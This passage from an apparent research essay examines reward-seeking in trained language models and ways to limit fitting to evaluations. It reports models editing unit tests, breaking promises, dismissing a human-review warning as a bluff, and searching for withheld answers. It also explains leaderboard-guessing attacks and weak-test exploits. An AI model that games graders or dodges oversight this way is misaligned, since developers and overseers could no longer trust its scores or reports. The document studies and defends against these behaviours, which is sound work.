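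Changing one belief at a time gives an ambiguous result. Suppose a model learns that the grader rewards building Python lists with compact list comprehensions rather than item-by-item for-loops. If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to satisfy the grader, or it may have inferred that users want them too. The researchers ran into this problem in early trials. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then fine-tuned it on documents about a fictional EU law that favoured comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law and switched to comprehensions.

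The final method therefore sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want for-loops. The other copy learns the reverse. The grader gap is

rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate of comprehensions in the second copy

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users instead would have a negative gap. If the documents make comprehensions more common in both copies by the same amount, the gap doesn't change. For many comparisons, the researchers replaced each rate p with its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because a rate close to 0% or 100% can't move much closer to that limit.

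They checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which they had trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps favoured the party each version had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's weak training and to the original model's preference for the grader.

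### What changed during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, of o3 from early to late in a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues tested three choices of coding style: comprehensions or for-loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program stop. The four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law) form six pairs. For each checkpoint, the researchers fine-tuned 36 models, one for each combination of style choice, pair and direction of conflict (3 × 6 × 2), and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

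The average gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints in all three pairs that included the grader. The gaps in the other three pairs changed comparatively little, so the later model had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences. The growth was clearest on the short Python tasks and on a set of tasks involving a promise. It was smaller on two other sets, where the evidence was mixed.

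Since coding style has no moral importance, the researchers also tested a conflict between honesty and finishing the task. In one condition, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task no matter what and leaders who demand honesty. The other condition swapped what the grader rewards and what the leaders demand. The model then had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain editing tool, although it needed that tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

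| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested only that condition would conclude that training had made the model more trustworthy. The other column shows that the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed about the grader. In a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, this belief also made a small difference at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

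### A model trained to reward-hack

Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to reward-hack. Redwood used reinforcement learning on coding tasks and rewarded any program that passed the unit tests. Both models learned to pass by editing the test files.

The average grader gap on comprehensions was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points. Redwood independently had the impression that the gpt-oss model internalized the training more strongly.

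The synthetic documents never mentioned editing tests, and choosing a comprehension over a for-loop doesn't involve it, so the training seems to have taught the gpt-oss model something broader than test editing. However, the trained model was compared with the original, not with a copy that received the same amount of training on tests it couldn't edit, so the rise could come from successful hacking, from reinforcement learning on test results in general, or from both.

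### Behaviour that changes with no score on display

On the short Python tasks, the model gives a single answer and sees no score or test result. Both copies receive the same prompts, which contain nothing about the grader's preferences, so any systematic difference between them must come from the fine-tuning. This test changes a belief in the model's parameters, whereas Hubinger's proposed test changes a displayed number. Because the model already sees no score, a developer can't remove its dependence on that belief by masking one.

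The experiment shows only that a trained model can act on a belief about its grader when it sees no score. It doesn't settle the hope from 2019, which concerned what an agent sees during training. The four o3 checkpoints came from one run, and the study had no second run in which scores and test results stayed hidden throughout. Hiding them might have slowed the growth of reward-seeking.

That conclusion assumes that the documents changed only the intended beliefs. Fine-tuning may have had other effects, and documents about a grader may be more convincing than documents about an invented law. A difference in how convincing the documents were could distort the size of the gap at one checkpoint, but it can't easily explain why the gap grew, because every checkpoint was fine-tuned on the same documents. A more serious concern is that the documents' claims generally appeared more often in the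 late checkpoint's reasoning, and these were almost always claims about the grader. Højmark and colleagues concluded that neither better recall nor longer reasoning adequately explained the trend.

The measurements also come mostly from short tasks, with one fine-tuned model for each setting. The researchers repeated one setting five times, using a smaller model and an earlier version of the method. The rates stayed within 4 to 6 points of each other, which is small compared with the 78-point difference in broken promises.

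### A hint about the reward in the prompt

A test that is easier to run puts information about the reward directly in the prompt. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a direct instruction conflicts with a hint that an odd number will earn reward. The late o3 checkpoint consistently gave the odd number more often than both the early checkpoint and the released model, even when the researchers reworded the instructions.

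Whether the model followed the hint depended heavily on the name of the field containing it. The model also followed the hint when the field was called "score" or "grade", increasingly so as training went on, but not under names such as "cost", "loss" or "evaluation". This counts against the simple explanation that the model obeys any conspicuous hint. Disguising the hint didn't reliably stop the model from following it. The late checkpoint decoded and followed a version written in a notoriously hard-to-read programming language.

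The researchers then told the model they would check a certain percentage of responses for compliance with the user's instructions. The percentage had some effect on the model's behaviour, but the model still sometimes followed the hint when a check was almost certain. In another version, the prompt warned that a human would read the reasoning behind any response that violated the instructions. The late checkpoint still gamed sometimes, and in some responses the model reasoned that the warning was a bluff. Telling the model that following the hint would be misaligned did not eliminate the behaviour either.

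The released o3 had received safety training, which probably explains its lower gaming rate. OpenAI's study of metagaming suggests that such training has uneven effects. Between the late checkpoint and the released model, the share of responses with metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in the log-falsification test, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test where high scores would block the model's deployment, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. The large drop in metagaming may have occurred because the model adopted better motives or only because it stopped writing this reasoning down, and OpenAI is still working on ways to tell which.

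Readers of the toy-environment post disagreed about what a model reveals by following such an obvious hint. One argued that it suggests the model wants reward in the current episode, since a model with a hidden long-term goal would avoid exposing itself. The post's author replied that the model hadn't been trained to appear aligned, so it had little reason to avoid exposure. The reasoning was also too convoluted to identify a motive. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both kinds of model, because both act on their beliefs about the grader when they expect to be graded.

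Their experiments show why a hint in the prompt is a poor way to measure how much reward-seeking has grown. When the prompt stated the grader's preference, the early and late checkpoints both followed it, but the late checkpoint didn't consistently follow it more. In five other prompt-based tests, including an odd-or-even task much like the toy environment, the early checkpoint appeared more reward-seeking in two, the late checkpoint in two, and they tied in one.

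A model may recognize an explicit conflict as a test and give the answer it thinks the tester wants. When the conflict appeared in the user's message, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points in two comparisons. Adding a short label that made the task look like a test reversed these gaps, to −9 and −5. The toy environment is therefore good evidence that o3's checkpoints act on information about reward, but weaker evidence about how much that tendency grew.

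### Do these habits come from environments that leaked answers?

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every frontier coding model tested looked for withheld answers in an environment where none could be found. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents that attacked an outside company during an evaluation were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

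Gui argues that the models learned in training to search for answers as a shortcut. Developers build many coding environments from real software projects, and if they prepare them carelessly, they can leave the official solution in the project's history. If a model finds the solution, it passes the tests, and the training update makes it more likely to search again. The habit can persist after developers block access to the solution, just as the cloned Pong player still relied on the score after researchers masked it.

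The explanation is plausible, but Gui ran no training experiment to test it. All the models had the same tools and instructions, so differences between them probably reflect how their developers made them. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, made no clear attempt to find a withheld answer, perhaps because its training environments leaked less or because of later safety training. A model may also know from its training text that software projects often contain later fixes, and look for them when it gets stuck. Attempts clustered on the hardest problems, which fits either explanation.

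The o3 run provides some evidence that leaks don't explain everything. OpenAI observed very little successful reward hacking in the training environments while reasoning about graders increased. If exploited leaks had caused that increase, we would expect more successful hacks, unless OpenAI failed to detect them. But reasoning about a grader differs from searching for answers, and Gui tested no OpenAI models. Leaks could therefore cause the searching even if they did not cause the increase in o3's reasoning about graders.

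A training experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would start with a model that had not yet received reinforcement learning on coding tasks and train copies of it on the same problems for the same number of steps. They would then give the starting model and every copy hard problems in an environment with no answers to find.

| Training environment | If only rewarded leaks teach searching | If training on test results is enough |
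|---|---|---|
| Answers leaked, and using them earns reward | More searching | More searching |
| Answers leaked, but using them earns nothing | No increase | Probably some increase |
| No leaked answers | No increase | More searching |

If the starting model already searched as often as the trained copies, the habit would have to come from its earlier training. The second row separates the effect of a leak being present from the effect of rewarding its use. Developers could also use that row to check whether detecting and penalizing solutions that use a leak works as well as removing every leak.

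The same experiment could test the hope from 2019. Researchers would train two versions of each copy, one that sees its scores after every attempt and one that never does, and compare their grader gaps. They would need to measure the gap as well as the amount of searching, because a model could learn to search project histories without becoming more responsive to graders in general. If hiding scores works as hoped, the versions that never saw them should have smaller gaps.

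The choice of model would matter. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* uses about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Its researchers found it unexpectedly hard to get Qwen 3 models to learn reward hacking through reinforcement learning unless they explicitly asked the models to look for hacks. In supervised fine-tuning experiments, GPT-OSS models that had learned to hack were much more likely than Qwen 3 models to do so on other coding problems. An experiment on Qwen 3 alone might therefore show that leaks do little lasting harm, even though the same leaks would change a GPT-OSS model considerably.

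## How much of a score can be shown safely?

An evaluation can return the exact score, a rounded one, only a pass or fail, or nothing until the score has clearly improved. Every reply reveals something about the test set, so an agent that submits often can learn enough to fit that set without getting better at the task. Competitors on public machine-learning leaderboards can do the same, so research on those competitions offers a way to calculate how much information leaks.

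### Climbing a leaderboard by guessing

On the competition website Kaggle, participants predict labels (the right answers) that the organizers withhold. They submit a list of predictions, see its score and try again. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a method that raises the score without any knowledge of the task. For a test set of n yes-or-no labels, it has three steps:

1. Submit k random lists of answers.
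2. Keep every list that scores above half.
3. For each label, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

A random list gets half the labels right on average, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or 0.8 percentage points for n = 4,000 labels. The lists that score above half exceed it by about 0.4/√n on average, so with 4,000 labels each kept list is right on any given label with probability 50.63%. Combining about k/2 kept lists by vote amplifies this small advantage. By the normal approximation, the final list's expected accuracy on the test set is Φ(√(k/(πn))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

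| Random submissions | Reported accuracy of the final list | Accuracy on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 50% |
| 500 | 58% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 71% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 81% | 50% |

Accuracy on new cases stays at 50% because the scores contain no information about labels outside the test set. The test score depends only on the ratio of submissions to test labels, so about 100 submissions are enough to reach roughly 70% on a test set of 100 labels.

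Rounding the score is a weak defence. Blum and Hardt prove that the method still works when the reported scores are off by as much as 1/√n, which is 1.6 points here. Coarse rounding does stop the cruder method of changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rises or falls. With exact scores, that cruder method reveals all 4,000 labels in about 4,000 submissions.

Even an agent that is honestly improving a program, rather than submitting random lists, keeps the changes that raise its score, and some of those raise it by luck. The agents in Askarbekuly and colleagues' study worked this way, so luck may explain part of the gap between their scores on the recordings they optimized on and their scores on the held-out ones.

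### Reporting only clear improvements

The Ladder is Blum and Hardt's remedy. It keeps one displayed number, the best error rate so far, and a margin η. For each submission, it does the following:

1. It calculates the submission's error rate on the hidden labels.
2. If this is lower than the displayed number by more than η, it rounds the new error rate to the nearest multiple of η and displays it.
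3. Otherwise, it displays the old number again.

Suppose η is 0.01 and the first submission has an error rate of 0.304, so the display shows 0.30. A second submission, at 0.297, leaves the display at 0.30. A third, at 0.286, changes it to 0.29, and a fourth, at 0.283, leaves it at 0.29. The participant can't tell whether the fourth was slightly better than the third or much worse.

The displayed number can fall only about 1/η times, so a short list of when it fell, and to what value, describes everything the participant has learned. There are therefore few possible histories, and each leads to one next submission if the participant follows a fixed strategy. The test set has to be accurate for this limited collection of submissions, not for every list anyone could write. After t submissions, this gives the bound

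P(|lowest true error so far − displayed error| > ε + η) ≤ exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) log(4t/η) + 1)

where "true error" means the error rate on new cases. With the best choice of η, the error of the display over k submissions is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). If the leaderboard reports every score, the guessing method produces an error of the order of √(k/n). With 4,000 labels, going from 10 to 1,000 submissions multiplies the error under full reporting by ten but raises the Ladder's bound by only 13%.

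With k submissions and a test set of n examples, no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n), even if participants choose all their submissions in advance. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) got closer to this limit with a randomized version of the Ladder algorithm, whose error shrinks as n^(−0.4) instead of n^(−1/3).

The guarantee is loose at practical sizes. For 4,000 labels and 1,000 submissions, the best η only limits the error to about 22 points at 95% confidence, twice what the guessing method gains under full reporting. The experiments are more encouraging. Blum and Hardt ran the guessing method against a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, using 4,000 labels for the leaderboard and another 8,000 to measure true accuracy. They adapted the attack to keep only the lists that moved the display. The Ladder's error stayed within what chance would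 produce among that many random lists, while full reporting was strongly biased. Each list that moves the display makes it less likely that another will, so few lists are included in the vote.

Honest participants seem to lose little under the Ladder. Blum and Hardt used it to recompute the rankings of a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams, and only a few places in the top ten changed. However, the contest had shown little overfitting, so it could test whether the Ladder disturbs honest rankings but not how well it prevents overfitting.

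The bound assumes that the test cases are independent draws from the population the developer cares about, and that the participant learns about the labels only through the display. Giving each participant a separate Ladder also requires that nobody has several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Copies of an agent that share notes are in effect one participant with many accounts, so a developer should give them a single display.

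The Ladder also can't replace the reward in GRPO training, which compares a group of attempts at the same question. If no attempt in a group beats the previous best score by the required margin, they all get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

### A hidden set with a budget

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a reusable holdout for analysts who have their own training data and want to check their conclusions on hidden data. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a model's average score on the two sets. If the averages differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training average, which the analyst already knew. If they differ by more, the model has probably overfitted, and Thresholdout returns the hidden average with random noise added and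 deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on pure noise, with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 hidden cases and 10,000 random attributes for each case. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a vote, as in the guessing method but with attributes in place of lists. The vote scored over 63% on an ordinary hidden set, although no model could truly exceed 50%. Thresholdout prevented this inflated score. In a second experiment, where 20 attributes carried some information, the analyst still found a good model with Thresholdout.

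The number of questions that are safe to answer can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. The proof requires independent cases, stricter settings than the experiment used, and a large hidden set. With 100 pass-or-fail tests, chance alone can give the average a standard deviation of 5 points, so it would often trigger the experiment's 4-point threshold even without overfitting.

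### What a coding agent can still fit

| What the developer discloses | What remains open to fitting |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail for the whole suite, after each submission | Weak tests, and lucky passes over many tries |
| Test inputs to the finished program, expected outputs to nobody | Weak tests, and answers that are already public |
| Part of the suite, with the rest hidden | The visible tests, and hidden tests that resemble them |
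| A score when the work is over | Nothing during that run, but the whole suite across runs |

**Pass or fail.** Even a single bit can be unsafe to show. The guessing method needs only one bit per submission, whether the score is above half. Each reply is informative because random lists land on either side about equally often. Each reply gives less information when a suite requires every test to pass, since most replies are "fail". An agent that may submit ten times and stops at its first pass can receive only 11 different sequences of replies, because the pass comes on one of the ten attempts or never. A list of failed tests, which the agents in ImpossibleBench received, can take 2^50 forms for a suite of 50 tests.

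Dwork and colleagues prove a general version of this for yes-or-no answers. If one of the two answers can occur at most B times, the probability of a misleading result rises at most in proportion to the number of possible sequences of answers. With 100 pass-or-fail answers, limiting passes to two reduces the number of possible sequences from about 10^30 to 5,051. A wrong program can still pass by luck. If each wrong program has a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is up to 10%.

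**Inputs without outputs.** Most coding benchmarks run the agent's program in an environment that also contains the tests or decides the verdict. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes SplitBench, a framework that separates running the program from grading it. When the agent stops working, SplitBench copies its files into a fresh environment without network access. A trusted grader sends in the test inputs, collects the outputs and compares them with expected answers kept outside that environment. The agent gets no feedback. In one task, the agent has to extend a scripting language. The program receives the expression `"abcdef"[::2]` and must return `ace`, but nothing in its environment contains that answer.

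The researchers converted 180 of 202 tasks from two benchmarks, and the new grader agreed with the original in 98.7% of comparisons. They then told Claude Opus 5.5 to pass each task without solving it, once with a description of SplitBench and once with the grading code as well. Of 307 completed attempts, 64 passed. None exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself:

- 47 exploited weak tests in the original tasks.
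- 12 relied on answers that were already public.
- 3 produced the right outputs without the required implementation.
- 2 exploited mistakes made in converting the tasks.

In one task, the agent had to find the number of tokens in a dataset, and the test checked only that the right number appeared somewhere in a file. The agent wrote every number below ten million to the file and passed, so withholding the answer made no difference. The model's own safeguards stopped another 53 attempts, so the success rate may not apply to a less restrained attacker.

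*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026) splits tests into a visible and a hidden set to write prompts for agents such as customer-support assistants. One coding agent turns a specification into tests, and another revises the prompt until all the visible tests, 40% to 70% of the total, pass. The main test for each rule is visible, but paraphrases, boundary cases and related variants stay hidden, so memorizing the wording of a visible test doesn't help much.

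Prompts that passed every visible test passed an average of 97% of the hidden tests for the original specifications, but only 78% after the specifications changed. The gap doesn't measure only overfitting, because the hidden tests differ from the visible ones by design and may be harder.

In production, Rehan moves the failed hidden tests to the visible set and revises the prompt again. This fixes real faults but uses up the hidden set. If 22 of 100 hidden tests fail and become visible, the remaining 78 are the ones the old prompt passed. A new prompt that is no better in general could score close to 100% on them, so the developer needs fresh hidden tests after each round.

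**A score at the end.** An agent that receives its score only after finishing can't fit the test set during that run. But a developer who runs 50 versions and releases the best one has queried the test set 50 times. Reinforcement learning queries it far more often, because training uses the score from every attempt to update the policy, even if the agent is never shown that score. To prevent overfitting to a test set, a developer has to count every use of its scores, including those the agent never receives.

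All of these limits address only chance features of a particular test set. They don't stop a shortcut that also works on new tests from the same source, such as returning 0 for every large input, as some programs in EvilGenie did. The Ladder would correctly report such a program as an improvement.

### What employers keep from workers

Economists have studied how evaluations affect how hard people work, which can be a different reason to withhold them. *The Incentive Effects of Interim Performance Evaluations* (Lizzeri, Meyer and Persico, 2002) models a worker who makes two attempts at a task. Effort equals the probability of success, and only the employer sees the outcomes. The worker cares about average pay minus the cost of effort, and pay can't be negative.

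Suppose effort costs are quadratic, and pay depends only on the number of successes and never falls as that number rises. If the pay scheme is fixed, telling the worker the first result then raises total effort or leaves it unchanged. For example, let effort e cost e²/2, and let the worker earn 0.8 for two successes and nothing otherwise. Without feedback, the worker's best choice is to make no effort. With feedback, a worker who succeeds on the first attempt puts 0.8 into the second. This prospect makes an effort of 0.32 worthwhile on the first attempt, so total expected effort is 0.32 + 0.32 × 0.8 ≈ 0.58.

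If the employer can redesign the pay, the conclusion reverses. Under mild conditions on effort costs, the employer pays less for any given amount of total effort when the worker doesn't know the first result. Feedback lets the worker adjust effort to that result, so the employer has to provide separate incentives after a success and after a failure. Lizzeri and colleagues add that telling workers about their ability can still benefit the employer, because workers can then concentrate effort where it is valuable. The line number in a crash report is closer to this kind of information than the count of passed tests is.

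In *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations*, Fuchs (2005) considers an employer who alone sees the output and could lie about it. If both sides are risk-neutral (they care only about averages), any workable contract has an equivalent with a constant wage and no feedback until the worker is fired. When the relationship has a fixed end, the best contract imposes a penalty only if every result was bad. A worker who learned of one success would know that the penalty could no longer happen, and would stop trying. In *Performance Feedback with Career Concerns*, Hansen (2013) finds that partial disclosure can be best when workers care about their reputation, with middling results revealed and very good or very bad ones hidden.

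In the models of Lizzeri and colleagues and of Fuchs, the worker chooses only how hard to work and can't manipulate the measurement. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) covers gaming. In its model, the worker has two tasks and privately knows which is easier, while the employer wants effort on both. If pay will depend mostly on one task but the worker doesn't know which, a risk-averse worker does some of each as insurance. This secrecy can work better for the employer than every transparent scheme the paper considers, for example when the worker only slightly prefers one task. It works worse if the worker has no private information or isn't risk-averse enough, or if the employer has little need for balanced effort.

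Several of these assumptions fail for a trained model. Reward is a number in a computer and costs the developer nothing, so the wage savings that favour secrecy in Lizzeri and colleagues' analysis disappear. Fuchs's problem of a lying employer also disappears if a program calculates the reward and uses it directly in the training update.

Ordinary reinforcement learning also maximizes average reward, which makes it risk-neutral. If a coin flip decides which of two tasks counts for 90% of the reward and which for 10%, training on the result is equivalent on average to training with equal weights. The agent therefore lacks the insurance motive behind Ederer and colleagues' result. Hiding which tests will count can still help, whatever the agent's attitude to risk. If 10 of 100 tests will count and the agent doesn't know which, hard-coding answers to any 10 earns an average of 10% of the credit.

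The economic models also assume that workers know the rules and recalculate their best response when the rules change. A trained model may instead keep habits it learned under earlier rules. Gui suspects this of the coding models that searched for withheld answers.

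## Can an agent see the signal and learn not to depend on it?

A developer can't always delete a misleading signal. A cloned driving policy may rely too heavily on the car's own speed, but it also needs that speed as an input. In other cases, the developer may not yet know which of, say, 30 inputs is misleading.

Several methods keep the signal in the system during training but try to stop the policy from relying on it. Some average a variable out after estimation, and others use an adversary to remove it. Instrumental variables help when the confounder is hidden noise. Other methods hide inputs at random, scramble the signal, penalize its use, or show it only to a part of the agent that doesn't choose actions.

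### One network for every possible mask

De Haan and colleagues assumed that the developer doesn't know which inputs cause the expert's actions. With 30 inputs, each of which may or may not be a cause, there are 2^30 possible masks, or about a billion. Training a separate policy for each is impossible, so they trained one network that works under any mask:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

X is the list of inputs, G is a list of zeros and ones of the same length, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so a zero in G erases an input. The network also receives G itself, which lets it distinguish an erased input from one that happens to be zero. During training, G is drawn at random, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from the inputs that remain.

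The trained network contains a policy that watches only the brake light, one that watches only pedestrians, and every other combination. The recordings can't show which one to use, so the developer has to search. If the policy can safely act in the environment, the search uses trial runs:

1. Draw a mask at random, favouring inputs with high weights. All weights start at zero.
2. Run the policy with this mask for one episode and record the total reward.
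3. Fit a linear regression of total reward on the masks tried so far. Its coefficients are the new weights.
4. Repeat, then keep the inputs whose final weights are positive.

In an invented example, the policy earns 100 when it sees only pedestrians, 20 when it sees pedestrians and the light, and 10 when it sees only the light or neither. If the search tries all four masks equally often, each input's weight is the average score with that input visible minus the average with it masked, which gives 60 − 10 = 50 for pedestrians and 15 − 55 = −40 for the light. The search therefore keeps the pedestrians and masks the light. It needs only one weight per input and a constant, so it doesn't have to try every mask.

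If an expert is available to answer questions, the search can use those answers instead of rewards:

1. Run the policy with random masks and collect the situations it reaches.
2. Select the situations where the masks lead to the most different actions, such as a nearby pedestrian with the light off.
3. Ask the expert what to do in them.
4. Search over masks as before, but judge each mask by how well its actions match the expert's answers.

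### How well the search worked

De Haan and colleagues tested both versions on the tasks where seeing the previous action had harmed the clones. In MountainCar and Hopper, they found the correct mask through trial runs. After tens of episodes, the policy earned nearly as much reward as a clone that had never seen the previous action. Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL) needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well in Hopper.

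Querying the expert also found the correct mask in both tasks, but recovered only part of the lost reward. The researchers compared this approach with DAgger, a standard method in which the imitator acts, the expert labels the situations it reaches, and the imitator is retrained on those labels. DAgger earned less reward with the same small number of queries. It needed hundreds of queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach similar rewards.

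Masking single pixels would be useless in the Atari games, so the researchers first trained a network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers that describe separate features. The compression itself reduced performance somewhat. Trial runs then improved the confused policy in all three games, and in Pong and UpNDown the improved policy matched a clone that used the same compression but was never given the previous action. The researchers also tested dropout, which trains the same network under random masks but then uses it with every input visible. Among the Atari games, dropout helped only in UpNDown. It also helped in MountainCar and Hopper, but much less than the search did.

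Expert queries didn't work in Atari. The researchers say this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for reward. For instance, a Pong player can disagree with the expert in hundreds of harmless frames, then lose a point through a single mistake.

The search also depends on each input having its own meaning. In MountainCar, the researchers mixed the three inputs using a fixed rotation, so that each new input contained some of the previous action. After 30 trial episodes, the reward was −145, against −137 for the unmixed inputs. With 20 expert queries, it was −165, against −140. A developer would face the same difficulty with a test log that mixes a crash's line number and the count of passed tests in one block of text.

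### When the search optimizes the wrong score

The search uses trial runs to find the mask that earns the most reward. In MountainCar, the reward measures success at the task, so a policy that copies its previous action earns little. If the reward is itself flawed, the search can select a mask that keeps the dependence the developer wanted to remove.

In the earlier error-log example, copying the expected outputs led to a higher pass rate than trying to repair the program. If some of the recorded programmers had copied those outputs, a search guided by the pass rate would keep them visible, because masks that include them lead to higher pass rates. More trial runs would make the search more likely to choose those masks.

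Answers from an expert who repairs programs honestly would avoid this problem. The masking procedure by Pfrommer and colleagues doesn't use rewards, so a flawed score can't directly distort its results. But it would probably keep the expected outputs too if the recorded programmers had used them.

### Hiding the suspect input at random

Dropout is simpler if the developer already suspects a particular input. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a driving network on about 60 days of driving. They applied dropout to the car's past positions, keeping only the current position in half the training examples, so that the network would not learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car was already slowing down.

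This forces the network to learn what else predicts the expert's action, but doesn't force it to ignore the past positions when they are visible. Suppose the action a has variance 1, the signal s equals a throughout training, and the task evidence is x = a + n, where the noise n has variance 0.25. A linear policy trained with s always visible gives s a weight of 1 and x a weight of 0. If s is replaced by zero in half the examples, the best weights are 1/3 for s and 2/3 for x, so the policy still depends on s, though much less.

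A flexible network that can tell when the signal is missing can do worse than this compromise, by using x in those examples and relying entirely on s in the others. The signal is always visible when the policy is used, so the policy would then behave as if it had been trained without dropout. De Haan and colleagues describe dropout as using the whole mixture of policies, whereas their method searches for one policy within it.

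When dropout was the only remedy, the *ChauffeurNet* model stopped for signs and red lights in simple simulated scenes. But it hit a parked car in about half of 20 harder scenes, and it never recovered when the researchers started it away from the centre of the lane. It improved greatly when they added artificial disturbances to the recordings and penalized it for collisions and leaving the road. In 20 scenes tested with and without a stop sign, the final model stopped only when the sign was present. The models in these tests all used dropout, so the results don't show how much it contributed.

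Ordinary dropout is even less suited to the problem because it switches off parts of a network at random, without targeting the suspect input. Qi, Abbeel and Grover (2022), in *Imitating, Fast and Slow*, tested it on three simulated robots whose observations included the previous action during training and random noise in its place afterwards. With dropout, average reward fell from 209 to 162 in Hopper but rose from −297 to −159 in HalfCheetah and from 160 to 230 in Walker2d. The experts earned 3,570, 9,892 and 4,585. These results are weak evidence about causal confusion because the clones had only four expert recordings, sampled at every twentieth step, and did about as badly without the previous action in their observations.

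### Making the signal uninformative

Qi, Abbeel and Grover also tested a signal that stayed reliable throughout training. An indicator switched on when the robot exceeded a certain speed, which usually meant high reward. They trained imitators with GAIL, so the robots practised in the environment while the indicator worked. With the indicator permanently off at test time, the robots earned average rewards of 1,733 in Hopper, 2,492 in HalfCheetah and 2,628 in Walker2d, compared with 3,506, 4,059 and 3,847 for robots trained and tested without any indicator.

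A developer can prevent such dependence by randomizing the signal during training. For example, each episode could show the agent scores from another, randomly chosen episode. These scores would look realistic but contain no information about the current attempt. In the linear example, the weight on s falls to 0 and the weight on x rises to 0.8, as they would if s were deleted.

Randomizing a signal instead of deleting it lets the agent learn to act with ordinary values on the display, so the final system can show real scores to its users without the display being unfamiliar to the agent. But as with deletion, the agent loses any useful information in the signal. A randomized crash report is as useless for finding a bug as a missing one, and may be worse if the agent initially trusts it.

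Randomizing s in only some examples is a compromise. If s is real in half the examples and random in the other half, its weight in the linear model falls to 0.125. A more flexible policy could still exploit s by comparing it with x, since a signal that agrees with the other evidence is more likely to be real.

Robotics researchers often randomize irrelevant features to prepare a policy for the real world. Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, varied the textures, lighting, depth readings and camera position in a simulator, then tested the policies on a physical arm. The policy succeeded in all five attempts at each of three tasks. Policies trained without randomization failed all 15 attempts, though they were perfect in the simulator. When the researchers varied everything except the camera's viewpoint, the policy moved a block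 to a target in four of five attempts but never picked one up or pushed one forward. A policy may learn to ignore the features that varied while still depending on one that didn't.

Proxies cause the same problem for randomization as for deletion. In the earlier example where the expert's action was T + S, randomizing S leaves its proxy P intact, so the policy again learns T + 0.8P. The developer has to find and randomize P as well.

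Qi, Abbeel and Grover instead had the agent plan during use. The policy proposes several actions, a simulator predicts what would follow each one, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward. With the speed indicator off, the planning agents earned 3,642, 5,465 and 4,527, about as much as planning agents that had never seen an indicator. This works because the agent can choose a good action that the policy proposed but didn't favour. But the method requires a simulator, and planning would make things worse if the predicted reward depended on a flawed score.

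### Penalizing dependence on the signal

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) studies inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. In its task, a robot arm delivers a coffee mug while following a preference such as "Stay away from the laptop". The state is 19 numbers, including the positions of the gripper, laptop, table and person. A language model reads the instruction and marks each number as relevant or irrelevant.

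The simplest use of this list is outright masking, which sets the irrelevant numbers to zero. *Masked IRL* leaves them visible and trains the reward model to minimize

error in fitting the demonstrations + c × Σ |r(s with input j changed) − r(s)|

where r is the learned reward and the sum covers every irrelevant input j. The change is a random number between 0 and 1, and c sets the strength of the penalty. If moving the person changes the reward for staying away from the laptop, the model pays for that dependence.

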